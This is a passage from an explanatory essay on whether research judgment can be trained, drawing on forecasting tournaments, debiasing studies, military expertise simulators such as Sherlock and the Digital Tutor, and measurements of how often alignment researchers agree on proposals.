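Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Variability depends only on the questions. Suppose Lena forecasts 100 experiments, of which 50 succeed. If she says 50% for every one, her calibration is perfect but her resolution is zero, and she scores 0.25 on the simpler scale. Omar says 80% for half of them and 20% for the other half, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed. He is just as well calibrated, but his resolution is 0.09, so he scores 0.16 and his forecasts, unlike Lena's,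 would help someone choose an experiment.

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Forecasters in general were still overconfident early on. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

The benefit lasted until the end of each tournament year, eight to ten months after the course. It's less clear whether it would last longer, because the project repeated the course at the start of the next year.

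The table may also overstate what a complete newcomer would gain, because it leaves out people who answered 30 questions or fewer and because returning forecasters make up much of the sample in the second and third years. Among newcomers alone, the improvements in the last three years were 10%, 3% and 7%, none of them statistically significant. Combining those years gives an effect size of roughly 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.5. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the same years. The trained group's written explanations contained more of the reasoning the course recommends, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate.

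The measured effect of training may also depend on how forecasts are scored. In 2025, other researchers rescored four years of tournament data with a time-weighted Brier score meant to capture foresight, and concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight.

### Practice, teams and selection

Forecasting for a year without the course taught people very little. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already competed scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they scored slightly worse than newcomers. They had seen their own scores on dozens of questions, so feedback alone doesn't seem to have been enough to improve their forecasting, as in the laboratory studies that Karelaia and Hogarth combined.

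Forecasters who returned to the same question more often were more accurate in most years. But someone who returns a week before the deadline has read more news, so this is weak evidence that practice improves forecasting. Training still improved scores after Mellers and colleagues accounted for the timing and number of forecasts, so it didn't work simply by making people return to questions more often.

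Working in teams helped about as much as training, or more, and selecting the best forecasters helped by far the most. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, in five teams of 12. The table shows average second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
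|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first week is the most relevant to research, because a scientist has to choose an experiment before there is any news about it. In that week, untrained people working alone did barely better than someone who always says 50%. Training improved their scores by 0.04, and superforecasters did better than the trained people by another 0.17.

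The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if their first-year results had been due to luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same for two years in a row. Besides being selected for their performance, the superforecasters worked with other excellent forecasters and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project had no comparison group of top performers working alone, so nobody can say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent and how much from the teams and the extra effort.

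Tests that take an hour or two can measure some of the talent for forecasting. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) followed 743 forecasters and found that the accurate ones tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter article about later work, a set of cognitive tests explained about 40% of the variation in forecasting performance. An organisation could therefore combine a short course with a short test, as the conference organisers did when they used a trial review to pick novice reviewers.

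### Debiasing in a single session

Another kind of short course tries to reduce particular errors of reasoning, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret new evidence in its favour. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people either play a computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. In one of the two games, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions from limited evidence. After each level, players get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their own choices were, and practice problems.

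Some of the problems resemble the design of an experiment. A cook makes a cake with honey instead of sugar, margarine instead of butter and brown flour instead of white. It turns out well, and she thinks the honey is the reason. The game teaches players to test this by taking the honey out and keeping everything else the same, whereas many people would bake another cake with honey.

In two experiments, each covering three biases, the games reduced biased answers by 46% and 32% immediately after training, and by 35% and 24% two or three months later. The videos reduced them by 19% and 26% at first and by about 20% later. People who had watched the video were better at naming the biases immediately after training, but the players were generally better at avoiding them. Dunbar et al. (2017) found that a different game also worked better than a video, and that longer and repeated play helped.

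Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests more than once. The tests were also obviously connected to the training, whereas people at work have to notice without a reminder that they are looking only for evidence for one side.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this with 290 business students in Paris. The students played the missing-neighbour game in a computer room and solved a business case in an ordinary class, and nothing indicated that the two were connected. Some happened to play before the class and others afterwards.

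In the case, a racing team has to decide whether to race on a cold day. The possible winnings make racing attractive, and a graph of past engine failures shows no clear link with temperature. A second graph shows the races without failures, and only someone who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

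Racing was the wrong choice, but 72% of the untrained students and 59% of the trained ones chose it. Some copies of the paper describe the difference as a 29% reduction, but it is 19%, the figure in the journal's abstract.

The schedule determined who trained first, rather than a random draw, and the students who trained before the class scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking. To address this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within a day of the class, before or after. Among these 50 students, 50% of those who trained before the class chose to race, compared with 86% of those who trained after it. Students' choice of day is unlikely to explain such a gap, though the sample is small.

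A more serious problem is that the case's only right answer is the cautious one, so a course that made students timid would have produced the same result. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, but confidence didn't explain the effect of the training, which is somewhat reassuring. A second case in which the team ought to race would have been a better check. The *BMJ* trial had the same weakness.

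### Later trials

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested a 40-minute session on more than half of the people who assess national risks such as floods and terrorism for one European government, and on 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups. The analysts were less biased than the students before the session, even on questions outside their own field. This suggests that experience reduces bias, although people who become risk analysts may have been less biased already. This study also had no untrained group. After the session, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions.

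Randomised trials as a whole give a smaller estimate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 trials with 10,941 students. Teaching had an average effect size of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39) compared with no debiasing. Every trial had weaknesses or unclear reporting that could have distorted its result, and few showed whether students reasoned better outside the classroom.

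A longer course may have a larger effect. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 397 students, some in a one-semester critical thinking class and the rest in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking class taught five rules, including not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and not to count money or effort already spent as a reason to continue. Students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, then spent the rest of the semester learning to recognise harder cases where it applied. Four of the five biases fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement was still there 16 months later on new questions. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. The students had chosen their own classes, so this evidence isn't as strong as a randomised trial, but Bishop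 and colleagues surveyed them at the start of the semester and could compare how much each group changed.

When Lena decides whether to drop an experiment halfway, she could use the rule about past effort and not count the two months she has already worked on it as a reason to work a third.

### Why an hour can be enough

A forecasting course teaches a few rules that apply to nearly every question, whereas a chess player has to learn tens of thousands of patterns. The forecasters already knew a good deal about politics, but many kept making the same mistake, so one correction could improve hundreds of forecasts.

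Suppose Lena is excited about her training method, which worked on a small model, and would give it a 60% chance of working on a large one. She then learns that 6 of the last 30 methods that worked on a small model also worked on a large one. If methods like hers succeed 20% of the time, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.32, while a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. Lower scores are better, so she can halve her expected score in a minute by changing her forecast to 20%, without knowing anything more about her method.

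In terms of the lens model, the course teaches people about a valid cue they were underweighting. Evidence from the tournament fits this explanation. Trained forecasters who said they had used comparison classes were more accurate, and the political advice in KNOW had no clear benefit. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and base rates may be easiest to find for the easier questions.

Rules are easiest to teach when they are simple and somewhat familiar, and when students get concrete examples and plenty of feedback. The same approach seems to work outside politics. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice gave business students less than 30 minutes of calibration training in an app, then had them forecast 52 American college football games over 11 weeks. The more demanding version of the training modestly improved their calibration and their Brier scores.

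Quick results mattered because they let the researchers compare hundreds of trained and untrained people within a year and revise the course for the next year. If each question had taken ten years to resolve, nobody would yet know whether the advice worked. The forecasters themselves don't seem to have learned much from their own scores.

### Which research judgments resemble tournament questions?

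Lena could easily turn a prediction about an experiment into a tournament question: "Will retraining on cleaned-up ratings cut the chatbot's errors from 36 in 100 to below 20 by 1 March?" The question has a deadline and a clear answer, and she could take a base rate from earlier experiments. An overseer could make the same kind of forecast before reading an AI system's results, then look more closely at any that surprised her.

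However, base rates are harder to find in research than in politics. Newspapers report which governments fall and which survive, but scientists publish their successes more often than their failures. If Lena counts only published methods, she may find that 25 out of 30 worked. She would need a laboratory's own records to get a useful figure.

None of these trials had people forecast research results, so the benefit for researchers is an extrapolation. It would be cheap to test. An organisation could randomly assign trainees to the course and have everyone forecast the same 50 experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.27, about what the newcomers gained, it would need roughly

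n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.27² = 215

people in each group. That is more than most research programmes admit in a year, but several could run the trial together.

Deciding whether a problem matters takes a different kind of judgment from forecasting. The tournament's forecasters didn't have to decide this, because intelligence agencies had already chosen which events were important. There is no future date on which anyone can check whether Lena should have worked on flattery instead of another fault, and two researchers who agree on every forecast may still disagree about which fault is worse.

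The Brier score also gives little reward for foresight about rare events, which include most breakthroughs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates would average about 0.149. One who also predicted every rare event perfectly would improve only to 0.125. A laboratory might value the second forecaster far more, since two or three correct predictions of a breakthrough could be worth more than all the other forecasts together.

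Lena can still forecast some of what her choice depends on: whether the chatbot's habit will survive into the next version, whether another group will fix it first, and whether companies would adopt her solution. Each forecast can be checked by a set date, and training might improve them. If she gives the habit only a 10% chance of surviving, she has a good reason to choose another problem, but if she gives it 90%, she still has to decide whether a chatbot that flatters people is a worse problem than one that invents facts.

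## Can years of experience be compressed into weeks?

A few rules can improve forecasting, but other work depends on having seen many particular problems. This usually takes years because the instructive ones are rare. Accelerated expertise is an attempt to shorten that time. Trainers collect rare cases that would take many years to come up on the job, have trainees work through them in quick succession, and correct the trainees after each one.

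A technician who meets a certain kind of fault twice a year sees 20 in ten years. With a simulator that presents one every half hour, she can work through 20 in ten hours. She may not learn as much from a simulated fault as from a real one, but the American armed forces have tested this way of compressing experience several times, with striking results.

### Sherlock

When an electronic unit on an F-15 fighter seems faulty, mechanics send it to a repair shop. A technician there connects it to a test station, a large machine that imitates the aircraft's signals and measures how the unit responds. The test station itself seldom breaks, so technicians get little practice at fixing it, and its faults are very hard to trace because technicians can see little of what the machine is doing. The faults also come in random order, so a beginner may face a very hard one before she has solved an easy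 one. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, puts the time to become an expert at eight to ten years.

The Air Force and the University of Pittsburgh built a computer tutor called Sherlock to provide the missing practice. It simulates the equipment, presents faults in order of difficulty and skips the slow routine steps. Trainees can ask for hints, but they get fewer as they progress. After each fault, trainees replay their solution beside a master technician's, with the master's reasons for each step. They then diagnose their mistakes and compare their diagnosis with the computer's.

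The researchers tested Sherlock on 41 airmen who averaged 33 months on the job, randomly assigning them either to the tutor or to their usual training with senior colleagues (Gott, 1996, *The Besieged Workplace*). The tutored group used Sherlock for one and a half to two hours a day over about seven days, or roughly 10 to 14 hours. Thirteen master technicians, who averaged just over ten years' experience, took the same tests. In the spoken tests, participants reasoned aloud through a fault.

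| Group | Spoken tests | Written test | Spoken test, unfamiliar equipment | Written test, unfamiliar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 59 and 58 | 75 | 55 | 72 |
| Sherlock | 95 and 91 | 87 | 82 | 80 |
| Masters | 85 and 86 | 86 | 91 | 88 |

Sherlock's effect sizes compared with the usual training ranged from 0.76 to 1.27. Technicians tend to swap parts when they have run out of ideas, and the tutored airmen did this much less often. They also took more of the voltage measurements that are difficult to make and interpret, but they did not work significantly more safely.

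The tutored airmen scored higher than the masters in the spoken tests on equipment the airmen had practised with. They kept most of their gains on unfamiliar equipment, but the masters did better there. The masters had apparently learned something in ten years of work that carried over to a new machine and that the airmen had not learned in a fortnight. The team that built Sherlock also wrote the tests, which may have favoured people who had learned Sherlock's approach.

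Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, report the more famous result that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. This figure probably comes from an earlier version of the tutor, since the airmen in Gott's trial spent only about half as long with it. The comparison covers only difficult faults, which technicians seldom see at work. Technicians also learn a great deal in four years at a repair shop that was not part of Sherlock's training.

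### The Digital Tutor

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried to use the Digital Tutor to turn new Navy recruits into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks. Expertise is usually said to take ten years.

The developers first auditioned computer experts by having each tutor a student for half an hour, and chose 24. These experts taught nearly all of a 16-week course, mostly one to one, while the developers recorded everything. About half of the project's money went on finding the tutors and running this course. The developers then wrote software that imitated the tutors. It gives students problems on real Navy computer systems, tracks what they try and prompts them to explain their answers. It rarely gives them the solution, and a human instructor helps when the software can't.

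In 2012, Fletcher and Morrison compared 12 graduates of the computer-taught course with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who had worked in the fleet for an average of 9.6 years. Commanders had picked these technicians as especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults based on ships' requests for help.

| Result | Digital Tutor | Fleet technicians | Classroom graduates |
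|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Share of those solved | 74% | 52% | 38% |
| Harmful changes left behind, per fault attempted | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Security exercise | 44% | 69% | 45% |

The effect size for repairing faults, compared with the fleet technicians, was

d = (132.38 − 70.00) ÷ 12.94 × 0.87 = 4.19

where the first two numbers are the teams' average scores, 12.94 is the standard deviation of team scores and 0.87 corrects for the small sample. On a written test of knowledge, which everyone took alone, the effect size was 3.11.

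An effect size of 4.19 is very large, but it comes from only four teams in each group, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.7. Team scores also tend to vary less than individual scores, because one member's strength can offset another's weakness, and this makes the effect size look larger. If a team's score were the average of three unrelated individual scores, 4.19 would correspond to about 2.4 for individuals, which is still very large.

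The comparison put the fleet technicians at some disadvantage. The faults came from a database of problems that technicians on ships had failed to solve, so few were of the kind they were good at. The written test covered a broad range of current knowledge, whereas technicians on large ships often specialise. The study also didn't randomly assign people to the three groups. These flaws might explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since the classroom graduates had also just finished a broad, up-to-date course and did far worse than the Digital Tutor's graduates.

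The fleet technicians won the security exercise, but with so few teams, their lead over the Digital Tutor's graduates was not statistically significant. The expert who was supposed to teach security in the human-taught course had been called back to his command soon after it began. His replacements knew less and mostly lectured, so the developers had no good tutoring to copy. This may explain the graduates' weaker result, especially since students from the human-taught course had also trailed fleet technicians on security three years earlier. In a separate network design exercise, the Digital Tutor's graduates had no significant lead.

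A later version of the course trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed and few with computing experience. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who looked for computing work had found it. Their median salary was $73,000, roughly what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned. There was no comparison group, but employers had at least judged the graduates worth hiring.

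Other organisations would find the Digital Tutor difficult to copy. The report by Fletcher and Morrison, its independent evaluators, describes the software only in outline. The software models what each student understands and uses this to choose the next problem, but the report doesn't explain how. Matuschak (2025), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, calls the published details too scant to build on and complains that Fletcher's later papers add little.

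### The nurses' unspoken cues

Experts can't always explain what they have learned, so trainers may have to extract it first. Some neonatal nurses, for example, can recognise an infection before a blood test detects it. Kahneman and Klein recount that researchers interviewed such nurses about particular babies, found cues that the medical literature had not described, and built a course to teach those cues to new nurses.

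*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows how such interviews work. Militello studied a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it and whose early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. She asked 19 nurses to recall a baby they had rightly suspected of having the disease, then drew up a timeline with each nurse and asked what she had noticed and thought at each point. She also asked about a false alarm and a case the nurse had missed.

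Textbooks usually gave one long list of signs. The nurses had learned which signs come early, which come late and which matter only in combination. They watched a baby more closely if its belly was slightly swollen. They usually called a doctor if they saw two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour. A hard or discoloured belly meant the baby needed attention at once. A new nurse could learn these rules in an afternoon, though recognising a worrying change in colour presumably takes practice.

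Militello expected the 14 nurses who averaged ten years in intensive care to use better strategies than the five with about two years. She found few differences. Two years may be enough to learn this task, but the less experienced group was tiny, and she compared what the nurses described, not how accurately they diagnosed babies. She also didn't test whether teaching the rules helped anyone. Trainers still use the method. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) describes interviews that supplied realistic scenarios for teaching nursing students to recognise sepsis.

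### ShadowBox

Good experts have little time to teach. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a way for trainees to learn from experts who aren't in the room, and Klein later adapted it under the name ShadowBox.

Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as what to do next or which cue to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note anything they missed that the experts noticed. If the experts disagreed, the trainees see the minority view too.

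Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested this on about 60 Marines who were learning to deal with civilians without antagonising them. All the Marines worked through four scenarios in about three hours, but only half saw experts' answers. By the last scenario, the Marines who had seen the answers picked the experts' first choice 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the others, an effect size of 0.63.

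Matching experts' answers is weaker evidence of skill than repairing a machine. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't put enough weight on winning civilians' trust. The five had plenty of combat experience but little experience cooperating with civilians, so excluding them was reasonable. But this meant the Marines' scores measured how far they had adopted an approach that Klein and Borders had already decided was right. Klein and Borders acknowledge that nobody checked whether the Marines later handled civilians better.

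### Would the same approach work for research?

Trainees using Sherlock and the Digital Tutor could find out whether they were right, because the equipment either worked afterwards or didn't. Some research decisions can also be checked. An instructor can plant an error in a report or reveal the result of an experiment that somebody has already run. But nobody can tell Lena whether flattery was the best problem for her to work on. A course could still show her what experts would have chosen, as ShadowBox does, but she might then learn their prejudices along with their judgment.

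Trainees in all these programmes got through cases quickly. Research trainees can do the same with finished projects. They can make a project's main decisions themselves in an hour and see each result immediately, even if the original experiments took two years.

The programmes also found experts to copy, mainly by asking colleagues and supervisors. That probably works for technicians, since everybody in a repair shop can see who gets the machine running. It is riskier in research, as the panels of well-published specialists in Wen and colleagues' study showed. A training programme should therefore test its experts on finished projects before recording their advice. About 47 decisions would be enough to identify someone who is right 70% of the time. If nobody beats chance on some type of decision, the programme has no expertise to copy and should look for useful cues in the projects' results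 instead.

Practice on old projects could also go out of date. In the Sherlock trial, the tutored airmen did much better than the others on equipment they hadn't seen before, which is encouraging. But that equipment was still avionics, and the masters still did better on it than the tutored airmen. An overseer who had practised on older AI systems might similarly do much better than an untrained person but worse than a good researcher when something truly unfamiliar came up.

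### A simulator for research judgment

No programme of this kind seems to exist for research, but the earlier ones suggest how to build it. A laboratory would collect finished projects, including failed ones, and divide each at the points where the researchers had to make a decision. At each point, trainees would see only what the researchers knew at the time.

Lena's project could be one of the cases. A trainee reads her notes from the first week and chooses between retraining the chatbot and reading two hundred old ratings. He also estimates the chance that retraining will cut the number of errors by at least ten. The simulator then shows that the errors fell from 36 to 31, and he records whether he believes the improvement is real. After he answers, it shows what happened when Lena repeated the run, along with the reasons an expert gave before seeing the outcome.

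If each case takes an hour, he could do six a day and finish 120 in four weeks. At two projects a year, Lena would need 60 years to complete that many, though she would learn much more from each of her own, including how to fix the code.

The hardest part would be showing trainees what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Lena retrained the model first, so her records don't contain the result of reading the ratings first. The laboratory could fill some of these gaps quickly, since reading the ratings takes an afternoon, but it couldn't go back and run a different three-year programme. The simulator would therefore teach people to choose and interpret experiments much better than it would teach them to choose problems.

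The cases would also have to come from documents written at the time. Someone who writes a case from memory knows how it ended, and may include the warning sign that turned out to matter but leave out others that didn't. Unpublished projects would make better cases than published papers, because papers mostly report successes and a trainee might recognise their results.

Along with each outcome, the simulator could give a base rate from the archive, such as how often methods that worked on a small model also worked on a large one. The trainee would then learn from many projects with each decision.

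A trial could copy the ShadowBox design. Everyone would work through the same cases, but only half would see the outcomes and the experts' reasons. Both groups would then make predictions about new projects from a different laboratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the trial would need about 10 people per group if the effect were as large as Sherlock's best result (d = 1.27), or about 40 per group if it were as large as ShadowBox's (d = 0.63). Several research programmes together could recruit that many people.

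Building the simulator might take longer than testing it. The Air Force programme that produced Sherlock ran for more than ten years, and the Digital Tutor took three years to go from its human-taught course to the test of the full version. Current AI models could probably speed up the programming and help prepare the cases, but someone would still have to persuade laboratories to share their failures.

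### Is there anything to learn from the record?

A simulator can work only if early information about a project helps predict how it will turn out. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that published papers contain useful cues. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained AI models to pick the more cited paper in each pair based on the titles and abstracts.

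Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted as right only if the model chose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The model scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training data ended. It also did well at picking which of two conference submissions had received better review scores. Training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the models had learned more than which authors are famous. Like the models trained on journal tiers, they had found regularities that a person might also be able to learn.

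Those regularities may have more to do with popularity than merit. In one example, a trained model chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the prediction that interest in the algorithm would last longer. This was a good prediction of citations, but it doesn't show whether either method works. A trainee who practised by predicting citations might just learn to follow fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

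The task was also easier than a researcher's. Abstracts usually report what the experiments found, whereas someone choosing a project has to decide before seeing any results. The task also left out pairs of papers with similar citation counts, which would have been the hardest to judge. Part of the improvement may have come from the models learning to give the same answer regardless of which paper came first. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6%, almost as high as the best of the trained models.

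It would be better to train people to predict the results of experiments than citations, and Wen and colleagues showed with their model that these results are partly predictable too.

People can't learn from as many examples as these models do. At nine minutes a pair, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 54 years to get through Tong and colleagues' training set. But the nurses' rules suggest a shortcut. If researchers could identify the cues a model relies on and confirm that they predict results, they could teach people those cues directly and use a few hundred cases for practice.

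## How do alignment researchers acquire judgment?

Alignment researchers learn judgment mainly by doing projects, usually with advice from someone more experienced. They have no simulator to practise on. A few have written down what helped them, but nobody has checked whether people who follow their advice judge research better than people who don't.

### Fast skills and slow skills

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and he has mentored many newcomers. He thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent matters. He compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and improves with more data. Research supplies very little data. A small experiment gives feedback within hours or days, but a researcher may wait months to find out whether a project was worth doing, and years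 to find out whether a broader research direction was. Nanda therefore expects people to become good at designing experiments long before they become good at choosing projects.

Taste, as he uses the word, includes gut feeling but also an understanding of how the models work and what other people have tried, which lets a researcher explain a hunch or overrule it. He considers conviction useful because it keeps people going through setbacks, but warns that researchers usually become sure of their ideas well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

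He advises collecting more feedback and learning more from each piece. Suppose Lena can't decide whether to retrain her chatbot or read the old ratings first. Before she asks her mentor, she writes down what she expects the mentor to say and why. If the answer surprises her, she asks what she missed and restates the reasoning in her own words until the mentor agrees she understands it. She can also practise on papers by guessing the method and the results before she reads on. She keeps a log of her predictions, and when a project fails, she works out whether the cause was bad luck, poor execution or a bad decision.

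For beginners in interpretability, Nanda recommends three stages:

- Spend at most a month on the basics, including some programming from the start.
- Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
- Then work in sprints of one or two weeks, review each one, and move on to something else unless it is going very well.

Beginners don't need to worry about having good ideas of their own during the second stage. They can borrow a problem, for instance by extending a published paper, and practise the skills they can get quick feedback on. Choosing problems comes last because it takes longest to learn.

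Someone who works in two-week sprints could finish about 25 a year, while Lena finishes two projects. Verifying a 70% hit rate takes about 47 choices, which would take her nearly two years of sprints instead of 23 years of projects. However, a sprint only shows whether an idea looks promising after two weeks. A researcher who drops every idea that needs longer may become good at picking quick ideas and learn little about slower ones. Interpretability also suits this approach unusually well, since many of its experiments are cheap and fast.

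### Olah's exercises

Chris Olah, one of the pioneers of interpretability, starts from the same problem. In Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a rough note that he says he might not fully stand by, he estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her choice of problems each year. His five exercises are meant to supply far more feedback, at the price of lower quality:

- List research ideas, have a mentor score each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
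- Watch what happens when other people try an idea you had.
- Interview researchers about how they choose problems.
- Read the history of science, and ask why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored.
- Ask where your own taste, and that of the researchers around you, has been wrong in recent years.

Watching other people try an idea is probably the most informative of these, because it produces a result instead of an opinion. A researcher who writes down a hundred ideas and has time to test one can still learn something about the other 99 if others try them. But failures are seldom published, so she will mostly hear about the attempts that worked and may conclude that her ideas are better than they are.

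Olah also warns against waiting for a perfect problem before doing any research. He suggests helping with somebody else's project, which gives a newcomer practical knowledge without committing her to a topic for years. For people who can't let go of a topic, he recommends spending a week or two every year or two listing the alternatives and asking which they would choose if starting again.

### What a mentor's answers are worth

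Nanda and Olah both use a mentor's opinion as a substitute for a result. How much this helps depends on how good the mentor's judgment is. If a mentor picks the better of two options with probability m, and Lena makes the same choice as the mentor with probability a, her own accuracy is

accuracy = a·m + (1 − a)·(1 − m)

provided that she is no more likely to depart from the mentor when the mentor is wrong. With a mentor who is right 60% of the time, matching 90% of the mentor's choices makes her right 58% of the time. If the mentor is only guessing, her accuracy stays at 50% no matter how well she learns to predict the answers.

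Some researchers distrust mentors' advice. In replies that Olah published with his exercises, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his research mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas everybody had called useless. Sergey Gorbunov advises graduate students not to listen to established researchers, though he admits that this could apply to his own advice. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but points to survivorship bias, since students who ignored good advice and failed are rarely asked for their opinion. He also suspects that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own direction from the start.

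A student who trusts mentors still has to decide which one to ask. If two experienced researchers would often give her opposite answers, she may be learning the preferences of the one she asks.

### How often alignment researchers agree

The main measurement of alignment researchers' judgment is TASTE, in which ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals as if they were mentors choosing projects for a four-month fellowship. Each researcher had about 90 minutes to score 15 short proposals alone, then an hour to discuss them with a partner, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of two peers who had not been part of that discussion.

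| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50%. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and only the strongly confident judgments ended up clearly above chance.

Even that improvement is uncertain. The 59% comes from 76 comparisons and the 68% from 65, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 25. The researchers could also change their stated confidence after talking, so the two figures cover different sets of judgments. One of the ten researchers supplied 30 of the 58 strongly confident preferences, and three supplied none. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores, though, agreement was 57%, so the conversations may have added something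 that averaging did not.

Researchers who agree 53% of the time may still have some judgment. By the same reasoning as for journal reviewers, if their mistakes are unrelated, each of them picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. Given the size of the sample, the true agreement could plausibly be as high as 58%, which would raise that figure to about 70%, but it could also be 50%, which would mean the researchers were guessing.

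Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement on the clear cases in the final benchmark by taking each proposal's score at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. A more common method, which needs a second researcher who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Choosing scores at random probably makes the 77% slightly too low, but the team tested its filters on the same judgments it used for the benchmark, which could make the figure too high.

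The best AI model in the August 2026 study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those 18, the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Much of the gap may therefore come from this habit. The models also worked alone, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

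### Why they disagree

An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause, so the shares are approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work in new situations | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and tractability | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
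| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Slower reading, clearer writing and a better knowledge of the literature might remove about a third of these disagreements, and a newcomer could learn to read more slowly in a day. Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to resolve. If Lena expects a training method to work on larger models and Omar doesn't, an experiment could settle it. Until somebody runs one, they can rely only on their past experience, which may differ.

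Researchers may never agree on how much weight to give different qualities of a proposal. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple proposal as a sensible first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking. A mentor can explain such a choice to a student, but no result will show the student which researcher was right.

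The researchers may also share a preference without noticing it. When Baig and colleagues had five AI models compare the proposals in each benchmark pair, the researchers tended to favour proposals that the models considered more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42). The models' ratings of importance hardly predicted the researchers' choices. The models may have misjudged the proposals, and the researchers had been instructed not to worry much about whether a project would fit into four months. But if researchers simply like novelty, they will agree more often without choosing better projects. Experts in the studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues also overrated the novelty of AI-generated ideas.

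### Agreement is not correctness

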